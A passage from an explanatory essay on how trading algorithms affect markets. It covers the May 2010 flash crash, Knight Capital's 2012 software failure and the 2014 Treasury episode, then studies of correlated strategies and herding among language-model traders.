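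The 0.17 basis points that autoquote saved in New York and the 0.53 that races cost in London are measured against different baselines, so the difference between them doesn't show that algorithms make trading more expensive. Hendershott and colleagues compared one step in automation with a market where clerks typed in the prices. Aquilina and colleagues compared a fully automated market with a hypothetical one in which the same programs trade but can't snipe, for example because the exchange holds frequent auctions instead of trading continuously. Algorithms can have made trading cheaper than it was with people, while the race between them keeps it more expensive than it needs to be.

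## How can algorithms that follow their instructions crash a market together?

The savings from automation on ordinary days depend on programs that keep posting offers. Many trading firms are free to stop at any moment, and a firm that fears a loss has good reason to. If enough of them stop while somebody is still selling, the result can be a flash crash, in which the price falls a long way and mostly recovers within minutes.

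The most closely studied crash of this kind hit US markets on May 6, 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by almost 1,000 points. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. Staff of the SEC, which oversees share trading, and the CFTC, which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. In the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, whose main findings came out that September, they traced it to one large automated sale in a market already short of buyers.

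### A sale that ignored price

Share prices had been falling all day, partly because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index. The contracts were worth about $55,000 each, or about $4.1 billion in total. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) names the seller as Waddell & Reed. The company owned shares and sold the futures as protection, because the sale would make money if share prices fell.

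An execution algorithm carried out the order. It was instructed to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Such a rule normally makes a big order less disruptive, because the program sells little when the market is quiet. The May 6 sale took about twenty minutes, whereas the regulators noted that the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using manual trading and algorithms that accounted for price and time.

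| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:45:28 | The broad market falls by a further 5–6%, to 9–10% below its opening level |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fall below 1,050 contracts, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
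| About 2:52 | The program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

### How passing contracts around sped up the selling

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, who rarely keep what they buy. Suppose one of their programs buys 100 contracts from the fund and reaches its holding limit. It then sells them to a second program at a slightly lower price, and the second sells them to a third. The 100 contracts have now traded three times, but nobody who wants to keep them has bought them yet.

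The regulators found an extreme case of this just before the pause. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading in those seconds. Together, they bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold.

The fund's program counted this trading as volume. To see what that does, suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, including the program's own sale. Then:

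program's sales this minute = 0.09 × total volume last minute

total volume this minute = 10,000 + m × program's sales this minute

If long-term investors buy everything the program sells, m is 1. If fast traders pass the contracts around, m is higher. The program's sales in each minute are then:

| Minute | Each contract trades once | Each trades 5 times | Each trades 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
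| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 5,280 |

Every contract sold in one minute adds 0.09 × m contracts to the next minute's sales, where m is the number of times each contract trades. The selling levels off if m is below about 11 (1 divided by 0.09). If m is higher, the selling keeps accelerating, even if nobody breaks a rule or makes a mistake.

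The true value of m on May 6 is unknown, but the program sold fast. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), used the exchange's confidential records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6. On the three days before the crash, volume averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute, at which the program would have sold about 530 a minute under the 9% rule. It averaged about 2,600 a minute before the pause. Some of that difference must come from the nervousness of the day, which raised trading volume independently of the program's selling.

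The program sold even faster after the pause. It sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in six or seven minutes, roughly 6,000 a minute, while the price was rising. Fast selling alone can't explain the crash, so the number of willing buyers must have mattered too.

### The buyers leave, and a pause brings them back

By 2:45:28, the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the quantity at the start of the day. At $55,000 per contract, those offers were worth less than $60 million, while more than half of the $4.1 billion sell order was still unfilled.

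At that point a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. It is designed for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can trigger the next by pushing the price down. When the mechanism detects that such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, it pauses trading before the orders execute. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopens with an auction. On May 6, buyers came back within those five seconds, and the price stopped falling.

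### How the fall reached shares

Some of the firms that bought E-minis from the fund were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. When the futures became cheaper than the shares in the index, they bought futures and sold either the shares or SPY, a fund that holds those shares. This moved the selling from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

Many firms program their systems to stop trading when prices move unusually fast, so that people can check whether something has gone wrong with the data or the software. According to the regulators, many systems did this on May 6. Some firms then resumed with wider spreads or smaller offers, and some withdrew altogether. This is prudent for any one firm, and a risk manager would probably criticise a system that could not do it. But the firms' systems all reacted to the same fall, so their offers disappeared at about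 the same time.

The order books for some shares then contained little except stub quotes, offers at absurd prices that market makers posted only to meet their duty to quote. A market order sent to such a book could trade at one cent. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple's briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many of those orders came from retail customers, some of whom had left stop orders to limit their losses. The exchanges later cancelled the trades.

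Accenture's share price fell to one cent when the E-mini was already recovering, more than three minutes after the pause in futures trading. The regulators therefore described two liquidity crises, one in the futures contract and one in individual shares.

### Was one order big enough?

CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, objected to the emphasis on the fund's order as soon as the regulators' report came out. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising, and nobody else in the market knew how large its order was.

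An exchange has an interest in defending its market and a customer's right to use it, but these figures are consistent with the regulators' own. The comparison with total volume is misleading because much of that volume was traders buying and reselling within seconds. The price depends on how much selling is left over for somebody to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated this by separating long-term buyers and sellers, whose accounts ended the day with a large net purchase or sale, from other traders. During the fall, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in the same period, so without it, other things equal, the two sides would have roughly balanced.

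That doesn't make the fund the sole cause. Other long-term investors were selling too, and removing any 34,000 contracts of their sales would have closed the gap just as well. But the fund's order was the largest change in any trader's daily position that year, and *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* supports the view that it was big enough. The paper measures orders against the pace of trading in each market and finds that the imbalances behind five crashes, including this one, were unusually large on that scale, though small relative to total volume.

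CME Group's point about the steepest few minutes is harder to answer. If the fund made less than 5% of the sales in those minutes, other traders' reactions must explain why the price fell so much faster than in the nine minutes before.

### What the fast traders did and did not do

To examine the role of high-frequency traders, the obvious suspects, Kirilenko and colleagues classified the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini. They identified a group that bought and sold throughout each day from May 3 to 5 without building up large positions. They called the 16 most active accounts in this group High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200 accounts, Market Makers.

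The 16 fast accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. The fund was selling 75,000. Firms like these can buy from a seller and hold the contracts for a few seconds until a buyer arrives, but they would not absorb an order of that size. Arbitrageurs and other traders who could hold positions for longer bought most of it.

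The researchers then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price. Over the three ordinary days, fast traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. They were especially active just before each move. When the lowest selling price was about to rise, they made 58% of the purchases that used up the last 100 contracts on offer at that price, compared with 34% of such purchases at other times. This is the sniping of outdated offers that the theory of the speed race describes.

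During the crash, the relationship between fast traders' holdings and the price was statistically indistinguishable from that of the previous days, but it changed for the slower Market Makers. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell significantly further as they sold. The Market Makers kept theirs until after the pause.

A program can make a crash worse without changing its behaviour. If it sells as the price falls and never holds much inventory, its selling is harmless when long-term buyers are waiting but adds to the fall when there are none. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the same study, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made the market more volatile. The later version makes more cautious claims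 about cause and effect, because prices and holdings influence each other, but its results are consistent with the earlier conclusion.

The trade records are seriously limited because they omit orders that never traded, so they don't show how many offers to buy the fast traders withdrew, or when. Kirilenko and colleagues' finding covers the trades that fast firms made but leaves the withdrawal of liquidity largely unexamined.

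### When the links between markets break

Arbitrage normally keeps the prices of the E-mini and SPY in line. In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue that the market became fragile because this link broke before the crash. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen describes how prices of the same shares drifted apart on different exchanges shortly before the fall. The shares whose prices diverged earliest were also the first to crash.

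When the gap was widest, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than other traders were offering to pay for SPY. On a $55,000 contract, that is an apparent profit of more than $550 for anyone who could trade in both markets. Traders would normally have closed such a gap within milliseconds, but this time they didn't trade enough to close it.

Because of the break, the fund's program was selling only to buyers in the E-mini market. Buyers of SPY might have paid more, but no arbitrageur was connecting the two markets. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's trading data, estimated that it sold for between $98.6 million and $229.8 million less than it should have, or about 2% to 6% of the order's value. On this account, the fund was one of the main victims of the crash, even though regulators had placed its selling at the start.

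Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. Arbitrageurs may have withdrawn because the market was becoming dangerous, in which case the broken link was initially a symptom of the crash and only later a cause. Causation could also have run both ways, if early withdrawals made prices more erratic and this drove out the remaining arbitrageurs.

Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at about the moment the crash began, which might explain why traders lost confidence in the link. Traders who relied on the reports saw increasingly out-of-date prices, and an arbitrage program can't safely trade on a price difference if one of the prices may be a minute old. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports started to carry a label marking them as late, and the recovery began straight afterwards. But the rapid trading may itself have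 caused the delay, by overwhelming whoever had to file the reports. Aldrich and colleagues call their explanation preliminary, and note that the label appeared shortly after the five-second pause, which makes it difficult to say which of the two ended the crash.

They also give a reason to doubt that the number of messages alone caused the crash. August 9, 2011 was the exchange's busiest day ever for message traffic. The market was under similar strain, and the E-mini followed much the same path through that part of the afternoon, but there was no flash crash.

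### The trader in London

In April 2015 US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. The CFTC charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade (CFTC, 2015). Sarao had modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices, always at least three or four price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders as the price moved, so other traders could see them but hardly ever trade with them.

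The scheme depended on other traders and on programs that estimate where the price is heading from the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book. Such a program can work exactly as designed and still produce a wrong estimate when the book contains orders that nobody intends to honour.

Sarao settled in November 2016, admitting the CFTC's allegations and pleading guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on May 6 his layering program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. Its orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book. The court found that these orders contributed to an extreme imbalance in the book, which contributed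 to the crash.

This contribution was probably small. Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. According to the CFTC's own complaint, the same program had run on more than 400 trading days, but there was only one crash like this. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether imbalances so far from the current price affect later prices. They found little or no relationship, and any detectable effect was minuscule. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash and could not have foreseen it.

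Not every expert agreed. Terry Hendershott, one of the economists behind the autoquote study, had suggested in an affidavit for the CFTC that Sarao's orders may have been partly responsible. The settlement left this disagreement unresolved because the court never had to weigh the competing experts. When a judge in Chicago sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention in January 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that the bogus trades "may have contributed" to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out a chain of events in which some program detected the distant orders and withdrew because of them.

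In response to the charges, CME Group (2015) stated that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That claim is hard to reconcile with a regulators' report in which the first of two liquidity crises occurred in E-mini futures.

A large sale, limited inventories, broken arbitrage and a misleading order book could all have been present at once, and most of the evidence for one explanation is compatible with the others. The evidence for the sale and the limited inventories is the strongest, because researchers could count the contracts. How much each factor mattered will probably remain uncertain, because nobody can rerun the afternoon without the fund or without Sarao, and the trading programs' code is private.

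### Knight Capital's faulty server

One firm's software can also disrupt a market on its own. On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital received 212 small orders from retail customers. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight's system turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. That is about 19,000 trades per order, and nearly 1,500 a second.

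The system was meant to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the market until they added up to the original amount. Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that a technician failed to copy Knight's new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server had once counted the shares already bought and stopped when the order was complete, but Knight had since moved that feature elsewhere without retesting the old code. The server therefore did not detect that an order was complete and kept sending more.

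Knight traded 397 million shares, acquired several billion dollars in unwanted positions (WilmerHale, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*), and lost over $460 million. The SEC (2013) found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards and announced a $12 million settlement.

Knight's server would have failed even without other firms' programs to trade against. Given a single order for 100 shares in a simulated market, it would have bought 100, then another 100, and kept buying. A similar test of the mutual fund's program in 2010 would have shown it selling 9% of the previous minute's volume, as the fund had asked. The consequences also differed. In 2012, most of the damage fell on Knight, which had made the mistake, while other firms' programs kept trading normally, many of them profiting at Knight's expense.

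Some incidents fall between these two. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in May 2024, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which worked normally and began selling the shares in pieces. It had sold $1.4 billion on European exchanges by the time the trader cancelled the order. Several share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes.

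### A sudden rise with no culprit

On October 15, 2014, the market for US government bonds, called Treasuries, had something like an upward flash crash. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., prices rose steeply and fell back again. The yield on the ten-year bond, which falls when its price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and recovered. That is a very large move for one of the world's most heavily traded investments. No important news came out in those twelve minutes, though weak US retail sales figures had come out at 8:30.

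Five US agencies investigated and found no single large order or faulty program to blame (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Joint Staff Report*, 2015). Trading never stopped and volumes reached record highs, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, so not everyone had left the market.

The quantity on offer had shrunk. Most of it came from banks that act as dealers and from principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, often at high speed. To protect themselves, bank dealers withdrew their offers to sell from time to time, according to the New York Fed's *Oct 15 Joint Staff Report Overview*. Trading firms stayed in the market and kept a narrow spread, but protected themselves by cutting the size of their offers. FIA, the trading firms' industry association, quoted these findings with approval, including the investigators' description of the cuts as "rational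 risk management".

A market maker can pull back without widening the bid-ask spread by offering fewer shares at the same price. Suppose it usually offers 500 shares at $10.02, and the next offer is at $10.06. To limit a possible loss, it can raise its price, which visibly widens the spread. If it instead offers 50 shares at $10.02, the spread stays the same, but somebody who wants 500 shares now has to buy 450 of them at $10.06 or higher. So the association is right that its members remained in the market, but their presence helped traders with large orders less than the narrow spread implied.

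The trading firms also did much of the buying that pushed prices up and much of the selling that later brought them down. There was an unusual amount of self-trading, in which two programs from the same firm trade with each other. The investigators couldn't tell whether the self-trading had affected prices, or explain why trading had been so heavy overall. They called their findings preliminary, according to JD Supra.

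The Treasury episode had the same reduced offers and fast reversal as May 2010, but no known trigger. This makes it more worrying in one respect. A regulator can ask funds to consider the price when selling $4 billion of futures, but has no such remedy for a move whose cause is unknown. Other cases had a clear trigger unrelated to trading. In April 2013, US share prices dropped and recovered within minutes after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House.

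### Thousands of very small crashes

Large episodes like these are rare, so it is hard to generalise from them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for much smaller ones in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8% in under a second and a half, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 of these events. Since people can hardly react within a second, the researchers argued that below this timescale the market becomes a system of programs reacting only to one another, with different dynamics from the slower market that people take part in.

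A single order can also cause a crash like this, without any program reacting to another. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, traced most such events to a type of order that US rules allow. It lets a trader keep selling on one exchange at lower and lower prices without waiting to see whether another exchange offers a better one. One such order, sent when few shares are on offer, can move the price down ten times in a few milliseconds. This is the same ordinary price impact as in the earlier example, where a 250-share order moved the price by a cent, but on a larger scale.

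Ten programs selling in turn can leave the same price record as one program selling ten times. The count of 18,520 is therefore good evidence that prices often jump faster than people can follow, but weak evidence that programs are triggering each other's trades.

### Do fast traders help or withdraw?

To find out who buys and who sells in sudden price moves, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, used Nasdaq records that mark trades by high-frequency firms. For 40 large companies in 2008 and 2009, they measured the price change in every ten-second interval and examined the most extreme 0.1%.

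On average, the fast firms helped by buying from other traders during sharp falls and selling to them during sharp rises. There was little evidence that they had started the moves. Their trading fits the pattern on ordinary days, when fast firms sell during temporary price rises. It also counts against the idea that such firms withdraw whenever a price moves quickly.

The result reversed when several companies' shares made extreme moves at the same time. The fast firms then took more liquidity than they supplied, adding to the pressure they would have absorbed if only one share had moved. A likely reason is that firms limit their total risk as well as their position in each share. A firm that buys one falling share can often offset the risk by selling something similar that hasn't fallen. If everything is falling, it can't do this, and each purchase brings it closer to the limit at which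 its programs must start to sell.

Fast traders are dependable buyers in most extreme price moves, but not when sellers across the whole market need buyers at once. Their average behaviour over years of single-share moves is therefore a poor guide to a day like May 6, 2010.

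## Do trading algorithms act more alike than people do?

How often fast trading firms are on the same side of the market depends partly on how similar their programs are. Firms keep their code secret, so researchers must infer that similarity from trades.

In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) found signs that trading programs in the currency market used highly correlated strategies, but that this did not make the market work worse, at least on average. They studied trades between euros, dollars and yen in 2006 and 2007 on EBS, an electronic platform where banks and funds exchange currencies. For each trade, the records showed whether a person or a computer had posted the offer, and whether a person or a computer had accepted it.

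The test relies on the fact that two traders can't trade with each other if both are buying or both are selling. If every program is trying to buy yen, they all have to buy from people. Suppose computers post 20% of all offers and accept 30% of all offers. If traders were matched at random, 1,000 trades would divide as in the first two rows below. If computers were often all buying or all selling, the second row would look more like the third.

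| | Person posted the offer | Computer posted the offer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 560 | 140 | 4 |
| Computer accepts, random meetings | 240 | 60 | 4 |
| Computer accepts, similar strategies | 260 | 40 | 6.5 |

In the real records, the ratio was higher for computers than for people in all three currency pairs. For euros against dollars, this was true every day.

Computers may have traded with each other less than chance would predict because their strategies were similar, or because programs withdraw outdated offers faster than people do. A program that looks for outdated offers will mostly find people's, which would reduce trade between computers even if their strategies had little in common. The records are therefore strong evidence of the shortfall in trade, but weaker evidence that the strategies were similar.

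### When similar trades steady a price

Similar trades can make prices more accurate. Suppose a euro costs $1.30 and a dollar costs 120 yen. A euro should then cost 156 yen. If it trades at 156.5, a program can sell euros for yen, change the yen into dollars and the dollars back into euros, and end up with more euros than it started with. If twenty programs do this, their trades are almost perfectly correlated, and they push the price back towards 156 until the profit is gone.

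Programs that buy whatever has recently risen have the opposite effect. Twenty of them push a rising price higher, which gives each a reason to buy more. Correlation strengthens the programs' combined effect, but the strategy determines whether that effect steadies or destabilises the price.

The currency researchers also looked for a link between computer trading and volatility. After they allowed for the growth of computer trading, none of the ten most volatile days for any currency pair was among the ten days with the highest computer share. This comparison can't establish cause, because a volatile day might attract programs or drive them away. The researchers therefore used the number of trading floors equipped for automated trading, which takes months to change and so can't respond to a single volatile day, and found no evident causal link between computer trading and higher volatility.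 However, one day in their data looks quite different.

On August 16, 2007, the yen rose sharply against the dollar at around 6 a.m. and again at noon, New York time. Both times, computers as a group were selling dollars aggressively, mostly to people, and the computers' orders were far more alike than people's. In the afternoon, people began to buy dollars, which partly reversed the move.

Traders widely blamed the carry trade, in which funds borrow yen at low interest and invest the money in currencies that pay more. To exit the trade, a fund has to buy yen to repay its loan. If many funds do so at once, the yen rises, and those that haven't yet repaid lose money. But people can cause such a rise without algorithms. In October 1998, before EBS allowed automated trading, the yen rose by about 7% against the dollar in a single day.

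### Selling because others sold

Quantitative funds choose shares by formula. In August 2007, quantitative funds that held similar positions all cut their borrowing at the same time and lost money together (Khandani and Lo, 2011, cited in Kohli, 2026, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*).

Borrowing can turn a small loss into a large sale. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $400 million and buys $500 million of shares. Its lender lets it hold shares worth up to five times its own money. If the shares fall by 2%, they are worth $490 million, and the fund's own money shrinks to $90 million. It may now hold only $450 million of shares, so it has to sell $40 million, or about 8% of what it holds. The sale lowers the price for every other fund that owns the same shares, and some of those funds then reach their own limits.

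These funds can end up selling shares without changing their view of them. Their formulas may have led them to make similar purchases long before, which does little harm while none of them has to sell. Once one does, the others' losses depend on how much they own of the same shares and how much they have borrowed. A person who had borrowed as much against the same shares would also have to sell, so the danger is not limited to software. Formulas add to it if they lead more funds to buy the same shares.

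### What fund filings reveal about AI

Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI now does this. US investment advisers publish brochures that describe their methods. In *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, Meng and Chen (2026) used 1,067 of these brochures to test whether the returns of funds whose advisers say they use AI move together more than those of other funds. They found no reliable sign of this.

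A keyword search ruled out 702 brochures. An AI classifier then checked the relevant passages in the other 365 for statements that the adviser used AI or machine learning in investment research or decisions. After the researchers settled ten disputed cases, 163 advisers counted as disclosing AI use. Only some of these could be matched to funds, which left 601 funds with disclosure and 1,422 without.

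Meng and Chen then measured how closely the monthly returns of pairs of funds moved together over twelve months. They compared pairs in which both advisers disclosed AI with pairs in which neither did, adjusting for fund size and for shares that both funds held. The AI pairs moved together slightly less. If the correlation between two funds whose advisers did not disclose AI was 0.80, the estimate implies about 0.74 for two funds whose advisers did. The uncertainty range runs from 0.65 to 0.81, so there may be no difference. If AI leads funds to buy the same shares, adjusting for shared holdings also removes some of the effect that Meng and Chen were trying to measure.

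They also examined three periods of market stress. For the shares each fund held, they calculated what proportion of the other funds in its group, weighted by size, had sold them heavily.

| Period | Extra overlap in sales among funds with AI disclosure | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 1.6 percentage points | −1.0 to 6.8 |
| August 2024 | 4.1 percentage points | −0.3 to 6.8 |
| April 2025 | 3.3 percentage points | −1.6 to 6.3 |

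All three estimates are positive, but none is statistically significant. The researchers calculated that the test could reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate tendency to sell together.

The result on returns also depends on which language model classifies the brochures. Meng and Chen had another model, Qwen3-235B, apply the same rule to the same passages. It accepted 47 advisers that the original classifier had not, and did not accept 71 that the original had. Agreement between the two was 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Meng and Chen had decided beforehand to treat anything below 0.60 as a sign that the labels were not robust.

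With Qwen's labels, the estimate roughly doubled and became statistically significant, so funds with AI disclosure appeared to move together less than others. With labels from a smaller Qwen model, the estimate was not significant. When the researchers used labels from an earlier AI reading for just the ten disputed advisers, the original estimate shrank by about two-thirds. No set of labels produced a positive estimate, but the size of the effect is unreliable because relabeling ten advisers can change it that much.

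Even perfectly accurate labels would be a weak measure of whether advisers share models. Two advisers that disclose AI may use unrelated systems, one to summarise company reports and the other to choose shares, while two that disclose nothing may both consult the same chatbot. The brochures are also current, but the returns go back to 2019, so a fund may be counted as an AI user in years when it did not use AI. A firm may not even know exactly which model it uses, because vendors update the models they host. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the version running may therefore not be the one the firm tested.

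Similar portfolios are not good evidence of shared models either. Between 2013 and 2025, the portfolios of 1,556 large US investment managers became about 67% more similar on one of Meng and Chen's measures. Without the ten largest companies, the rise was only about 13%. Much of the rise came from those ten companies, which can take up more of every portfolio even if managers don't change how they choose shares.

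### Language models that trust their own information

In an experiment, researchers know which model makes each decision. Hansen and Lee (2025) ran one to test whether language models herd, and reported it in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They define herding narrowly, as ignoring one's own information to follow the market. By this definition, traders who make the same trade because they read the same news are acting alike but not herding.

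Hansen and Lee used AI traders to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) had run with 32 finance professionals. An asset starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal of the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. Traders also see earlier traders' decisions and the current price. For each signal they might get, they decide whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The AI traders ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

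When everybody knew there was news about the asset, the models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions, while the professionals did so in 46%. The professionals herded about 5% of the time, and the models never did.

In a harder version, the traders knew there was news, but the software that set the price did not have this information. It allowed for the possibility that trades were random and moved the price too slowly, so copying earlier traders was sometimes the most profitable choice. In updated results, Hansen and Lee (2026) report what happened in this version and when they coached the models to maximise profit.

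| | Finance professionals | Language models | Coached language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |

The uncoached models avoided herding partly by mistake. In one round, the earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that with a bad signal, the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value was 30 and Claude should sell. But four purchases and a sale suggest that the others had three more good signals than bad ones. Claude's bad signal cancels one, and the remaining two make the odds (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in favour of 100. The expected value is therefore about 84. (Hansen and Lee's exact figure is 83, because a few trades are random.) Since this is above the price, Claude should have bought whatever its signal was.

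A firm that uses a language model to trade will want to remove mistakes like this, but doing so could lead to herding. The last column shows that the coached models herded about eight times as often as the professionals. Hansen and Lee argue that less herding could mean fewer bubbles, but they accept that successful coaching complicates this argument.

The experiment also gives each trader an independent signal, so traders who follow their own signals add variety to the market. Customers who use the same model to read the same news have identical "private" information, so the model can make a market more uniform even if it never copies anybody. If all of the uncoached models had received the same signal, nearly all of them would have made the same trade. The professionals would have been more divided, since only half of their decisions followed the signals consistently.

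Models can also share odd mistakes. Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. The models followed their signals in only 51% of decisions and did the opposite of what the signals implied in 25%. Finance professionals might also find these colours confusing. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do better on both tests.

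### A run on a fund

It can also pay to copy others because their actions change what one's own investment is worth. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, studied this with a mutual fund whose investors can withdraw early. There are 50 investors, of whom 30 choose whether to withdraw and 20 always stay. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells them in a hurry. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays gets:

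2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

θ (theta) is the strength of the fund's investments, between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.6 and nobody withdraws, staying pays 1.20, which is better than withdrawing. If the other 29 withdraw, staying pays only 0.79. The tipping point is 20 withdrawals. Everybody should withdraw when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above a threshold slightly over 0.75. In between, each investor should do what the others do.

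The researchers filled the fund first with 30 Q-learning programs and then with 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning. The Q-learners trained for 500,000 rounds. All 30 copies of R1 got the same description of the game and no practice.

The Q-learners all made the same choice, withdrawing when θ was below about 0.56 and staying when it was above. The language models agreed when one choice was clearly better, but split when the best choice depended on what the others did. In their written reasoning, the ones that stayed expected everyone to settle on the outcome that was best for the group. The ones that withdrew expected everyone to play safe, assumed each investor was equally likely to stay or withdraw, or simply avoided the worst case. They were all running the same model with the same instructions, but the instructions gave them no reason to prefer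 one of several sensible ways to think about the others.

This is evidence against the idea that the same model always makes the same decision. But it comes from only one model, and from a game where the model's reasoning is so finely balanced that tiny numerical differences between runs can change it. When each of the 30 language models instead got its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all used the same kind of reasoning and made different decisions only because their estimates differed.

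When the researchers added a risk of default, the Q-learners began to withdraw even when staying was better for each of them whatever the others did. Staying now paid 2 (less the cost of others' withdrawals) with probability θ, and otherwise nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, so the change should have made no difference, and it barely affected the language models.

Their learning rule explains this. After each round, a program updates its estimate of what an action is worth:

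new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else withdraws, so staying is worth 1.60 on average. If a program has learned this value, five defaults in a row lower its estimate to 0.94, which is below the safe payoff of 1, so it starts to withdraw. Five defaults in a row have a probability of about 1 in 3,000, but they are likely to happen over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Once a program withdraws, it no longer gets data on what staying would have earned, except when it experiments, which it does less and less often. Each withdrawal also makes staying less profitable for the other programs.

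Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that gets burned once and never again sits on a stove, even a cold one. The programs had separate estimates and never communicated, but they all became too cautious because they used the same rule and defaults. In other games, Q-learners earn more by learning to compete less, but here the caution they learned lost them money.

### Habits that come with the model

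*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) ran markets in which a single language model supplied all 20 traders. Each trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per period, and a share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability. The average dividend of 0.7 is a 5% return on 14, so a share was always worth 14, and every trader had the information to work this out. The researchers tested fourteen models, and also ran markets of 24 traders split evenly between two models.

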